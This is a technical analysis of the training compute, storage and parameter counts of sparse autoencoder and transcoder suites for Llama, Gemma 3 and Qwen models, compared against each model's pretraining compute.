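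Llama 3.1 8B's long pretraining explains little of the difference from Gemma Scope, though. Training the 131,072-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B took about 8.1% as much compute as pretraining the model, 44 times the share for Llama Scope's dictionaries of the same size. Google trained dictionaries at six sparsity settings, while the Fudan group used one, and trained each dictionary on five times as many tokens, which together account for a factor of 30. Llama 3.1 8B also took 1.6 times as much compute to pretrain as Gemma 2 9B, but Llama Scope has slightly more parameters at this dictionary size, which offsets a little of that difference.

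Experiments on the same model suggest that the short training didn't hurt the dictionaries much. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* measures explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that a dictionary reproduces, at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Doubling the training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised the best result from 68.0% to 68.1% for a 32K dictionary and from 71.1% to 72.0% for a 128K dictionary. A 32K dictionary therefore seems to gain almost nothing in reconstruction after the first several hundred million tokens. However, the dictionaries in these experiments used 32 active latents instead of Llama Scope's 50, and explained variance doesn't measure how easy the latents are to interpret. Users probably lose more from having only one sparsity setting, since anyone who wants sparser or more faithful dictionaries must train them.

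### The buffer

To train without stored activations, the program keeps the language model, the dictionary and a buffer of activations in memory together. It runs the model on text until the buffer is full, then shuffles the buffer and trains the dictionary on batches drawn from it. Once the dictionary has trained on half the buffer, the program runs the model on new text to refill it and shuffles the old and new activations together. Without shuffling, a batch could come largely from one passage, whose tokens have related activations, and the dictionary would learn from a narrow range of text at each step.

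The replication script sets a buffer of 500,000 activations and batches of 2,048, so half a buffer lasts about 120 training steps. Training a 128K dictionary uses 6,400 half-buffers. Each activation takes about 8 KB, so the buffer takes up about 4 GB at any time.

According to the Llama Scope paper, a single A100, an Nvidia chip with up to 80 GB of memory, is enough for training. The language model needs 16 GB at 16 bits. A 128K dictionary needs about 17 GB if the program stores its weights, its gradients and the optimizer's two running averages at 32 bits each. The buffer brings the total to roughly 37 GB, which fits on the 80 GB chip. The script also has an option for dictionaries of 524,288 latents, which the released suite doesn't include. One of those would need 69 GB before adding the model, so the script uses two chips.

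Running the language model in a 16-bit format saves time and memory but changes the activations slightly. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured the effect on the small model GPT-2, where the 16-bit forward pass was 2.2 times faster. When Yeung trained one dictionary on 16-bit activations and another on 32-bit activations, with everything else identical, only about half the latents in one had a close match in the other. Changing only the random seed left even fewer with a match, 23%. Dictionary training is unstable enough that a tiny change in the data alters many latents, so a 16-bit forward pass does less harm than the low match rate suggests. These were short runs of 33 million tokens.

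### What two terabytes would hold

The Llama Scope paper lists 2 TB of storage and a read speed of 500 MB per second as the requirements for training from disk. Two terabytes hold about 244 million activations from one site, which is 30% of the training tokens for a 32K dictionary and 15% of those for a 128K one. Storing every activation once would take 6.6 TB and 13 TB, respectively. A team with a 2 TB disk would have to refill it several times or train on the same activations repeatedly.

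Training repeatedly on the same stored activations looks workable here. With enough repetition in the layer 15 experiments, a 32K dictionary came within half a percentage point of its best explained variance using 40 million different activations. A 128K dictionary did so using 160 million, and both sets fit on the disk.

Reading speed is more of a problem for small dictionaries than for large ones. At 500 MB per second, the disk supplies 61,000 activations per second. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half that speed, it could train a 128K dictionary on 24,000 activations per second or a 32K dictionary on 97,000. The disk would therefore be fast enough for the larger dictionary, but the chip would be idle more than a third of the time with the smaller one.

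Compressing activations lets a disk hold more of them. Yeung found that 4-bit storage, which takes a quarter of the space of 16-bit, can damage the dictionary less than changing the random seed does, as long as the program first rescales each coordinate to a common range. Without rescaling, a few very large coordinates use up most of the available precision, and the dictionary loses more latents than it would from a new seed. At 4 bits, 2 TB would hold nearly a billion activations, enough to train a 32K dictionary without repeating any.

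Gemma Scope's storage was so much larger because Google kept 8 billion tokens per site, 33 times as many as 2 TB holds for Llama 3.1 8B, used 4 bytes per number instead of 2, and stored every site of every layer at once. The Fudan group would have needed 1.7 PB to store 1.6 billion tokens for all four positions in all 32 layers.

### The price of running the model again

Discarding activations saves disk space but takes more arithmetic, because the model must process the text again to train the next dictionary. For each token, a full forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 billion FLOPs. Training a 128K dictionary on that token takes 6.4 billion, and training a 32K dictionary takes 1.6 billion. A chip that trains one 32K dictionary with its own copy of the model therefore uses about 90% of its arithmetic to run the model.

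If all 256 dictionaries trained on the same number of tokens, with a separate run of the model for each, producing the activations would take four times as much compute as training the dictionaries. With the script's token counts, it would take 3.3 times as much, because the larger dictionaries train on more tokens. Several changes reduce this ratio.

| How the program gets activations | Activation compute, relative to dictionary training | Everything, as a share of pretraining |
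|---|---|---|
| A full model run for each dictionary | 3.3 | 0.89% |
| The same, stopping at the layer it needs | 1.5 | 0.51% |
| One run per layer, stopping there, for all eight dictionaries | 0.25 | 0.26% |
| A short run for each dictionary, then repetition | 0.28 | 0.26% |
| One run for the whole suite | 0.02 | 0.21% |

Even the most wasteful method, separate full runs of the model, takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. At half of peak speed, those runs would take about 8,800 A100-hours, in addition to 2,600 hours for training the dictionaries. The runs would cost about $18,000 at $2 an hour. Storing 1.7 PB on disk would cost $34,000 a month at $20 per terabyte, so the runs cost about as much as 16 days of storage, or about a week if each run stops at the layer it needs. OpenMOSS's notes on training describe generating activations as they are needed as more suitable for academic research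 because it doesn't require vast storage, which is correct at these prices.

Storing activations was easier to justify for Gemma Scope because Google used each one more often. Most sites in the 9B model had eleven dictionaries, counting sparsity settings, while each position in Llama Scope has two. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library for training cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent at one layer can help to predict MLP outputs at later layers. They found that storing activations takes less time than generating them during training once they are reused enough, especially as many machines can write the files in parallel. They recommend generating activations during training for quick experiments with designs and settings, whereas Lieberum and colleagues recommend it when the settings are already known. These recommendations can both be right, because a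 brief trial needs too few activations to justify writing them to disk, while a long series of full-length retraining runs does justify it.

Sharing one run removes nearly all the extra arithmetic, but every dictionary that shares it must be in memory at once. At the 16 bytes per parameter used above, all of Llama Scope would need 2.7 TB of chip memory, or at least 35 A100s. The eight dictionaries of a single layer would need 86 GB, so they would fit on two A100s along with the model and its buffers. Two A100s is a modest requirement for a sixfold saving in activation compute over separate runs that stop early. However, the group would have to choose the training settings for all eight dictionaries in advance, and a failed run would waste more work.

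Repeating stored activations avoids this coordination. For a single dictionary, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* gives the saving over fresh activations as

N(C_gen + C_SAE) / (U × C_gen + N × C_SAE),

where N is the number of activations used in training, counting repeats, U is the number of different ones, and C_gen and C_SAE are the compute for generating one activation and for training on it. With 40 million different activations, a 32K dictionary in Llama Scope would take about a seventh of the total compute. With 160 million, a 128K dictionary would take a little over a third. The files would take up 0.3 TB and 1.3 TB, and the program could delete each one before starting on the next site.

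The evidence for this method comes only from the residual stream, and it is weakest for rare features. A feature that appears with probability p per token is missing from U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and repeating those activations during training doesn't add it. If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, the chance that it is missing is about two thirds for a sample of 40 million activations, and about 1 in 3,000 for the 800 million fresh activations used in the replication script. Rare features hardly affect explained variance, so a dictionary could lack many of them and still explain almost as much variance.

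## Gemma Scope 2 and 110 petabytes

Unlike the Fudan group, Google continued to store activations for its second suite, which was released in December 2025 and covers every layer of its five Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. The storage is about five times what the first Gemma Scope needed.

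Neither total measures arithmetic. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists every kind of dictionary in the suite but gives no compute total or number of training tokens. Neither figure seems to have been published since, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) still cites the 2025 paper for the suite.

McDougall and colleagues largely kept the first suite's training method and describe only what they changed, so the estimates below assume the same token budgets: 4 billion tokens for the smallest dictionaries, 16 billion for those with a million latents, and 8 billion for the sizes in between.

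### What the suite contains

The five Gemma 3 models have 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, and 188 layers in total. The sites are the same three as before. The table counts only dictionaries for the base models, which Google had pretrained but not yet tuned for chat. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's inventory.

| Part of the suite | Layers | Latents | Target active latents | Dictionaries | Parameters, trillions |
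|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | All | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 | 2,256 | 2.07 |
| Transcoders | All | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 | 1,504 | 1.45 |
| SAEs at three sites | Four per model | 16K, 64K, 256K, and 1M on the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 | 600 | 0.67 |
| Transcoders | Four per model | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 | 360 | 0.22 |
| Crosscoders | Four per model, jointly | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 | 40 | |
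| Cross-layer transcoders | All, in 270M and 1B only | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 | 16 | |

That makes nearly 4,800 dictionaries, plus a few repeats with different random seeds. McDougall and colleagues also list a chat version of every entry, which would double the number.

Each transcoder comes in two forms. One has the usual encoder and decoder, and the other adds a skip connection, a d × d matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output, so the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. In the 27B model this matrix has 29 million entries, compared with 2.8 billion parameters in a transcoder with 256K latents. The skip connection reduces reconstruction error and increases the transcoder's size by 1%, but releasing both forms doubles the number of transcoders to train.

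A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the residual stream of several layers, to capture features that span more than one layer. Cross-layer transcoders do something similar for MLP blocks but need far more compute and storage per latent, which is probably why only the two smallest models have them.

Google trained wider dictionaries at every layer than in the first suite, but used only two sparsity settings instead of five or six. A new training penalty made it easier to use fewer settings. With the usual penalty on every active latent, developers find out how many latents are active only after training. The new penalty grows with the square of the difference between the number of active latents and a chosen target, so the team could set a target of 10 or 100 and get roughly that number.

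Google's model card for *Gemma Scope 2* recommends a medium sparsity of 30 to 60 active latents for most tasks, and advises people to use the four-layer sets unless they are doing full circuit analysis. Circuit researchers need every layer, and the sets that cover every layer come in only two sparsity settings, one below the medium range and one above it.

### Over a trillion parameters

For one token, the three sites across all 188 layers produce 1,857,536 numbers. One dictionary of each size at each site therefore has

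2 × 1,857,536 × (16,384 + 262,144) = 1.03 trillion parameters.

This closely matches "over 1 trillion", so the announced figure probably covers only one sparsity setting, as the figure in the first announcement seems to. That leaves out most of what Google trained. The total rises to 2.1 trillion with the second sparsity target, 3.5 trillion with transcoders at every layer, and 4.4 trillion with the extra dictionaries at four layers. Chat versions double that to 8.8 trillion.

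The crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders would add more. How much depends on whether their listed sizes are totals or latents per layer, which the inventory doesn't specify. Even without them, the suite has about eight or nine times as many parameters as the announcement's minimum, and storing those parameters at 32 bits each would take 35 terabytes.

### What fills 110 petabytes

Those 35 terabytes are only 0.03% of the reported storage. Google DeepMind doesn't specify what the 110 petabytes contain, but almost all of it must be activations. At 4 bytes per number, 8 billion tokens at three sites take up

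1,857,536 × 4 × 8 × 10⁹ = 59 petabytes,

which is only a little over half. The transcoders need one more vector per layer, the input to the MLP block, and storing it would add 21 petabytes. Some smaller items follow from the inventory.

| Stored data | Petabytes |
|---|---|
| Three sites, every layer, 8 billion tokens | 59 |
| Transcoder inputs, every layer, 8 billion tokens | 21 |
| Another 8 billion tokens at four layers, for the million-latent dictionaries | 2 |
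| Separate copies for the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders | 4 |
| Total for the base models | 86 |

The separate copies may not have been necessary. A dictionary that covers several layers needs the activations from all of those layers for the same token, so it can't use files that the team shuffled separately for each layer. It can use each layer's files if they all list the tokens in the same order.

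That leaves about 24 petabytes to explain. Activations from the chat models could account for some of it. If the team stored the same sites and the transcoder inputs for these models, the activations would take up 10 petabytes per billion tokens, so 2.4 billion tokens would fill the gap. That is a lot of chat data. LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two sources of prompts, has a million conversations, which at 1,000 tokens each would be only 1 billion tokens. The team could have sampled several responses to each prompt, but it is at least as likely that it kept a reserve of extra base-model tokens, as it did for the first suite. Without any chat data, storing the three sites and the transcoder inputs for 11 billion tokens instead of 8 billion would take 110 petabytes.

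The team may not have stored the transcoder inputs, because it could have calculated them from the other files. Gemma 3 adds the output of the MLP block to the residual stream, and the suite's SAEs train on both that output and the residual stream after the addition. Subtracting the MLP output from the later residual stream gives the residual stream before the MLP, and normalising the result gives the transcoder's input. This works only if both files list the tokens in the same order. If the team did it this way, 110 petabytes would hold nearly 15 billion tokens at the three sites. Switching to 16-bit storage would double any of these token counts, but McDougall and colleagues don't mention such a change. The published figure is consistent with the old token budget plus a moderate amount of extra data, but it isn't enough to determine what that extra data was.

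The 27B model accounts for half of the storage for the base models, and the 12B model for another 30%. The first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of its largest model, so most of the growth in storage comes from covering every layer of the large models.

At $20 per terabyte per month, the rate used above for the first suite, 110 petabytes cost $2.2 million a month. The sets that cover the whole model have 20 dictionaries per layer (12 SAEs and 8 transcoders). Running the language model separately for each dictionary, and stopping at the layer it needs, would take 2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about $2.6 million at $2 per TPUv3 chip-hour and half of peak speed. Storage is cheaper only if the project finishes within about five weeks. Training all 20 dictionaries at a layer together from one run would reduce the compute cost to about $170,000, less than the price of three days of storage. In the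 27B model, those 20 dictionaries would need around 460 GB of chip memory, which a company with Google's hardware could certainly provide. At these prices, as with the first suite, storage makes sense mainly for a team that wants to retrain at will.

### Five models, one dictionary size

Google trained dictionaries of the same sizes on all five models, so the suite makes it easy to see how the compute ratio changes with model size. The table is for one dictionary of 262,144 latents at each of the three sites in every layer, with 8 billion training tokens and one sparsity setting.

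| Model | Layers | Width | Attention output length | Pretraining tokens | Dictionary parameters per model parameter | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 1,024 | 6 trillion | 81 | 10.7% |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 1,024 | 2 trillion | 45 | 18.1% |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 2,048 | 4 trillion | 33 | 6.6% |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 4,096 | 12 trillion | 25 | 1.7% |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 4,096 | 14 trillion | 18 | 1.0% |

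The parameter counts and pretraining tokens for the four larger models come from *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which doesn't cover the 270M model. The 270M model's token count comes from Google's model card, *gemma 3 270m*. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives the layers and widths of the larger models. Those of the 270M come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), which lists them for a model built from it. The attention length for the 12B model is inferred from its parameter count. The calculation leaves out the three largest models' image encoder, which Google kept frozen while training them.

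The share falls by a factor of about ten from the smallest model to the largest. The dictionaries for the 27B model take 22 times as much compute as those for the 270M model, but pretraining takes over 230 times as much. Most of the fall comes from the parameter ratio, which drops from 81 to 18 because adding width and depth enlarges the model faster than it enlarges a dictionary with a fixed number of latents. The rest comes from the 27B model's longer pretraining.

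The 1B model breaks the pattern because Google pretrained it on only 2 trillion tokens, a third as many as the 270M. If Google had pretrained all five models on 14 trillion tokens, the shares would fall steadily with size, from 4.6% to 2.6%, 1.9%, 1.4% and 1.0%. The largest share would then be less than five times the smallest, so attributing all the variation in the table to model size overestimates its effect.

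The 270M model is also an unusual endpoint for a comparison across model sizes, because most of its parameters are embeddings. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, it has 170 million parameters in embeddings and only 100 million in its layers. In the 27B model, embeddings are about 5% of the parameters. Leaving embeddings out would raise the smallest model's share from 10.7% to 29% and barely change the largest model's. Counting them is right for compute, as it was for Gemma 2, but it makes the dictionaries look smaller relative to the layers they cover.

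As with Gemma 2, the shares exclude the compute used to produce distillation labels. Google trained the Gemma 3 models with a teacher, whose size affects the small models' shares most. If the 1B model's teacher had 27 billion parameters, producing the labels would have taken nine times as much compute as training the student, and including that compute would lower the 1B model's share from 18% to about 1.8%.

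The real suite has much more than one dictionary per site. If they were trained with the old token budgets, all the SAEs and single-layer transcoders for the base models would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is more than three times the compute for the first suite, about 10% of the 27B model's pretraining compute, and 7% of the pretraining compute for all five models together. By model, the dictionaries would take about 65% of pretraining compute for the 270M, 105% for the 1B, 35% for the 4B, 8% for the 12B and 5% for the 27B. So Google may well have used more compute to train dictionaries for its 1B model than to pretrain it. Training six sparsity settings at every layer and site instead of two would have added 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly doubling the total.

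These estimates count full matrix multiplications, at 12dM operations per token. That seems right for the single-layer dictionaries, because McDougall and colleagues tried routines that skip the zeros and found no benefit in extending them to JumpReLU dictionaries at this scale. The SAEs subtract a trainable bias before encoding, as the first suite's did.

A few dictionaries went through an extra training stage that the estimates don't include. After ordinary training, the team put the dictionary's reconstruction back into the language model and adjusted the dictionary so that the model's predictions changed less. Each step needs a normal run of the model, a second run from the dictionary's layer upward with the reconstruction in place, and a backward pass through the same upper layers. Halfway up the 27B model, this takes about seven times as much arithmetic per token as ordinary training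 of a dictionary with 256K latents. The total compute is manageable because the stage is short and the team used it on only a few dictionaries.

### Starting the chat versions from the base versions

To make the chat dictionaries, the team copied the weights of each base dictionary and continued training on activations from the chat model. Training them from scratch on the same budgets would have taken another 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The new training text combined users' prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with responses written by the Gemma chat models, so the dictionaries trained on the kind of text these models produce in use.

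Training a dictionary from random weights means finding its directions before refining them. The tests on Gemma 2 suggested that most directions in a base dictionary already suit the chat model, and McDougall and colleagues report that the copied dictionaries converged faster and reached their sparsity targets more reliably. They don't give the length of this second stage. Each billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10²² FLOPs for the single-layer dictionaries, or 12% of the compute for the base set, so a stage of a billion tokens would have saved nearly nine tenths of the compute needed to train from scratch.

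Copying also makes the two versions easier to compare. If the dictionaries were trained from different random weights, a researcher would first have to match up their latents. With copying, a latent in the chat dictionary usually descends from the latent in the same position in the base dictionary, so a change in its direction is evidence of what chat tuning did. But the copied dictionary starts with no latents for features that exist only in the chat model, and a short training stage may not create many. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier work in which few latents needed replacing, but they publish no comparison with chat dictionaries trained from scratch for Gemma 3.

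## The Qwen suites and mixture-of-experts models

The first Gemma Scope suite's token budgets can substitute for those missing from Gemma Scope 2, but Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026, has no earlier suite whose budgets could be used. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method but gives no token count, chip-hours or FLOPs. Qwen's model card for one of the larger sets of dictionaries lists the matrix shapes but nothing about training. Those shapes are still enough to set a rough upper limit on the training compute.

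### What Qwen-Scope contains

The suite has 14 groups of dictionaries for seven models. Each group has one dictionary for every layer of one model, all with the same number of latents and sparsity setting. Every dictionary takes the residual stream as input.

| Model | Layers | Width | Latents per dictionary | Active latents | Parameters per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 | 3.8 billion |
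| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 | 19.3 billion |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 | 3.2 billion |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 | 17.2 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 | 53.7 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 | 6.4 billion |
| | | | 128K | 100 | 25.8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 | 5.4 billion |
| | | | 128K | 100 | 21.5 billion |

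The last column is calculated from the others. The 544 dictionaries have 253 billion parameters in total and take up about half a terabyte at 16 bits.

For the first five models, the dictionary size is always 16 times the model's width. One group therefore has roughly twice as many parameters as its model, whatever the model's size, whereas this ratio varied more than fourfold in Gemma Scope 2. The last two models are mixtures of experts, and for these Deng and colleagues added dictionaries 64 times the model's width to capture finer features. The larger dictionaries also use twice as many active latents, so comparing the two sizes can't separate the effect of size from that of sparsity.

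Covering only the residual stream takes a third of the compute and storage needed to cover three sites of the same length. It rules out most circuit analysis, but Deng and colleagues had other uses in mind, such as steering a model's output, detecting toxic text and choosing training data. Having dictionaries for every layer still helps with these uses, because nobody knows in advance which layer will work best. When the team used a few latents to detect toxic English text, a fairly narrow band of middle-to-late layers gave the best results.

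### Bounding an unreported cost

For Qwen3-8B, only one quantity in the formula for the compute ratio is missing. Qwen's model card gives 8.2 billion parameters, so the parameter ratio is 19.3 / 8.2 = 2.36. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion pretraining tokens for every Qwen3 model. If each dictionary trained on t tokens, then

R = 2.36 × t / (36 × 10¹²).

R would reach 1% only if t were about 153 billion tokens. The most training tokens used in the suites covered so far is 16 billion, for Gemma Scope's million-latent dictionaries. At the other extreme, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers of a later Qwen model, used only 110 million.

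| Tokens per dictionary | A suite that used this budget | One group for Qwen3-8B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | 0.0007% | 0.0014% |
| 1.6 billion | Llama Scope, 128K latents | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 8 billion | Gemma Scope, most dictionaries | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 16 billion | Gemma Scope, million-latent | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| 153 billion | None | 1% | 2% |

The two groups for Qwen3-8B therefore probably took less than a quarter of a percent of the model's pretraining compute.

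This ceiling is based on what other teams have done. Deng and colleagues could certainly have trained on far more tokens, but they probably did not, because the extra training would have improved the dictionaries very little. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries of similar size had nearly stopped improving by about a billion tokens. Neither a shortage of text nor the cost would have stopped Deng and colleagues from training for longer. They used Alibaba's own pretraining data, and training one group on 153 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 32,000 A100-hours at half of peak speed, which comes to about $63,000 at $2 an hour.

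An upper limit should also allow for smaller uncertainties in the formula, two of which raise the ratio. First, the team used the extra loss term for reviving inactive latents, which adds about 10% to the arithmetic. Second, Qwen3-8B, unlike Gemma 2, has separate input and output embedding tables. The input table is used only for lookups, so about 0.6 billion of the model's 8.2 billion parameters add no arithmetic. With both corrections, a group would reach 1% at about 130 billion tokens instead of 153 billion.

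Other details lower the ratio. The example code on the model card doesn't subtract a bias from the activation before encoding it. If training worked the same way, the right count is 10dM operations per token instead of 12dM, which almost exactly cancels the two corrections. The dictionaries also use TopK, so routines that skip the zeros could have cut the remaining arithmetic several-fold.

The exact pretraining total is also missing for the Qwen3.5 models, which Alibaba says only were trained on "trillions" of tokens of text and images. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down*, the company reports using considerably more data than for the previous generation. If that holds for the smaller Qwen3.5 models too, assuming 36 trillion tokens for them overstates the dictionaries' share of pretraining compute, so the estimate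 still works as an upper limit. Under that assumption, training all 14 groups on 8 billion tokens per dictionary would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 0.1% of the pretraining compute for the seven models together.

### When only some parameters work on each token

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP block in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each of the 48 layers has 128 experts, and the router picks eight. The layer sums their outputs, weighted by the router's scores, and adds the result to the residual stream, as in a dense model.

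*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the model 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active on each token. These two totals show how the parameters divide. If the experts hold X billion in all and everything else holds Y billion, then

X + Y = 30.5 and (8/128)X + Y = 3.3,

so X is 29 and Y is 1.5. The experts hold 95% of the parameters, and each token uses a sixteenth of them. The attention blocks and the embeddings make up nearly all of the rest.

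Pretraining compute depends on the active parameters and is 6 × 3.3 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² = 7.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, less than half of what Qwen3-8B took. Disk and memory depend on the total parameters, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them must be available. The compute and storage for a dictionary depend on the width of the residual stream, not on either parameter count, and that width doesn't change with the number of experts.

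| | Qwen3-8B, 64K latents | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 128K latents |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 8.2 billion | 30.5 billion |
| Active on each token | 8.2 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Dictionary parameters, one group | 19.3 billion | 25.8 billion |
| Dictionary parameters per active parameter | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Share of pretraining compute, at 8 billion tokens | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| Tokens per dictionary needed to reach 1% | 153 billion | 46 billion |
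| Model weights, 16-bit | 16 GB | 61 GB |
| Dictionary weights, 16-bit | 39 GB | 52 GB |
| Stored activations, 8 billion tokens, 16-bit | 2.4 PB | 1.6 PB |

Each dictionary has 537 million parameters in both columns, because the mixture-of-experts model has half the width but its dictionaries have twice as many latents. That model has a third more layers and took 40% as much compute to pretrain, so the compute for its dictionaries is 3.3 times as high relative to pretraining. The dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, however, take up more than twice as much disk space as the model, while those for Qwen3-30B-A3B take up less than that model does. Using the total of 30.5 billion parameters in the formula for R would give a parameter ratio of 0.84 and understate the compute ratio ninefold.

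Part of the difference comes from the choice of 128K latents. Comparing the dense Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, at the same dictionary size shows the effect of the architecture alone. If both had dictionaries of 80K latents, the set for the mixture-of-experts model would be a quarter of the size, because the model is narrower and has fewer layers. But its pretraining takes only a ninth as much compute per token, so its compute ratio would still be more than twice as high.

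The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that its mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters. Developers therefore get similar performance with much less compute, but the compute and storage needed for dictionaries fall by less. They may not fall at all if the number of features worth finding grows with everything a model has learned rather than with the part active on a given token. That would be a good reason for the larger expansion factor, but Deng and colleagues publish no test of how many latents these models need.

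The 6N rule is also less accurate here, because sparse experts don't reduce the attention comparisons it leaves out. Most of the Qwen3 pretraining text was in sequences of 4,096 tokens. At that length, the comparisons add between a quarter and a half to the compute for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 7% to 15% for Qwen3-8B, depending on whether the program skips comparisons with later tokens. The true share for the mixture-of-experts dictionaries is therefore somewhat lower than the table's 0.17%.

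One dictionary per layer, trained on the experts' combined output, would cover the MLP site with no more compute or storage than in a dense model of the same width. Giving each expert its own dictionary would require 6,144 dictionaries. At 32K latents each, they would hold 825 billion parameters, 128 times as many as one dictionary per layer. Training them all on the same text would take only eight times as much compute, because each token reaches eight experts per layer.

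### The suite for the instruction-tuned models

Most Qwen-Scope dictionaries were trained on base models, and only Qwen3.5-27B has dictionaries trained on its instruction-tuned version. According to the model card, the base dictionaries are reasonable for studying tuned models in most situations, which fits what Lieberum and colleagues found for Gemma 2. A separate team at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless trained dictionaries directly on the tuned Qwen3 models. They described the suite in June in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* and planned to release the weights in the following months.

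They do report token counts, so the compute is easy to estimate. The last three columns are calculations that use a width of 2,560 for the 4B model and assume the 1.7B model has every combination of size and sparsity.

| Model | Layers and sites | Latents | Active latents | Tokens | Dictionaries | Training FLOPs | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | All 28, three sites | 16K, 64K | 80, 160 | 5 billion | 336 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 0.46% |
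| Qwen3-4B | All 36, three sites | 16K | 80 | 7 billion | 108 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | Layers 0 to 8, residual stream | 64K | 160 | 9 billion | 9 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.015% |

The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The team took a 10-billion-token sample and set aside a tenth for evaluation, which leaves the 9 billion listed for the 8B model. Public data makes the suite easier to reproduce than Qwen-Scope. But these are English web pages, and the models are multilingual and tuned for conversation, so the dictionaries may miss features that appear mainly in chats or other languages.

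Nearly three quarters of the compute went to the smallest model, and four fifths of that went to its 64K dictionaries. The larger size did not always help. At the attention site, He and colleagues found that replacing the activations with a 64K dictionary's reconstruction preserved the model's predictions less reliably than using a 16K dictionary's at the same sparsity. They suggest that a larger dictionary breaks stable features into less consistent fragments. But they used the same training settings throughout, which may also have suited the smaller size better. Ruling that out would take more training runs.

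The team gives no specific reason for stopping at layer 8 of the largest model, saying only that training is expensive and that the remaining layers will come later. This explanation is believable given their hardware, 14 Nvidia H20-3e chips that each peak at about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half that speed, training the dictionaries in the table would take 26 days, not counting the time to run the language models.

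Training the 27 missing dictionaries would take another 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about nine days. Generating the activations in one shared run would raise the total to ten days, while a separate run for each dictionary, stopping at the layer it needs, would raise it to a month. Activations from later layers take more compute to generate, since those from layer 8 require only the first quarter of the model. The team could still have covered every layer with a similar amount of compute for dictionary training by using one sparsity setting instead of two on the 1.7B model. That would have saved 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, slightly more than the missing dictionaries need.

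## Suites trained on small budgets

He et al. trained each of their Qwen3 dictionaries on 5 to 9 billion tokens, and Google used up to 16 billion. Some groups have recently trained dictionaries on a few hundred million tokens or fewer, at a cost an individual could afford. These dictionaries do almost as well on standard tests, but it is less clear that their individual latents can be trusted.

### 170 transcoders in 140 chip-hours

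In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied what transcoders add to a model's own neurons, the hidden units in each MLP block. They trained five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B, using about 140 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. A transcoder covers one MLP and the model has 34 layers, so "five" should mean five sets, or 170 transcoders. The sets are probably the five designs compared in the paper: two ordinary TopK transcoders, with 32 and 64 active latents, and three variants that tie latents to neurons.

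An H200 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, it performs 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in 140 hours, or 0.2% of the 9.3 × 10²² that Google used to pretrain the model. At an assumed $3 an hour, training all 170 transcoders would cost about $420.

The 12dM rule gives a higher figure. The team's standard run has 15,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, or 490 million tokens. With 262,144 latents in each transcoder, the five sets would take 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is 0.7% of pretraining and more than the chips could do in 140 hours even at peak speed, so the software must have skipped much of the multiplication by zero. Ideal sparse routines would reduce the total, including five runs of the language model, to 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which fits 140 hours at 26% utilization. The figure to compare with other suites is the 0.7%, or 0.14% per set.

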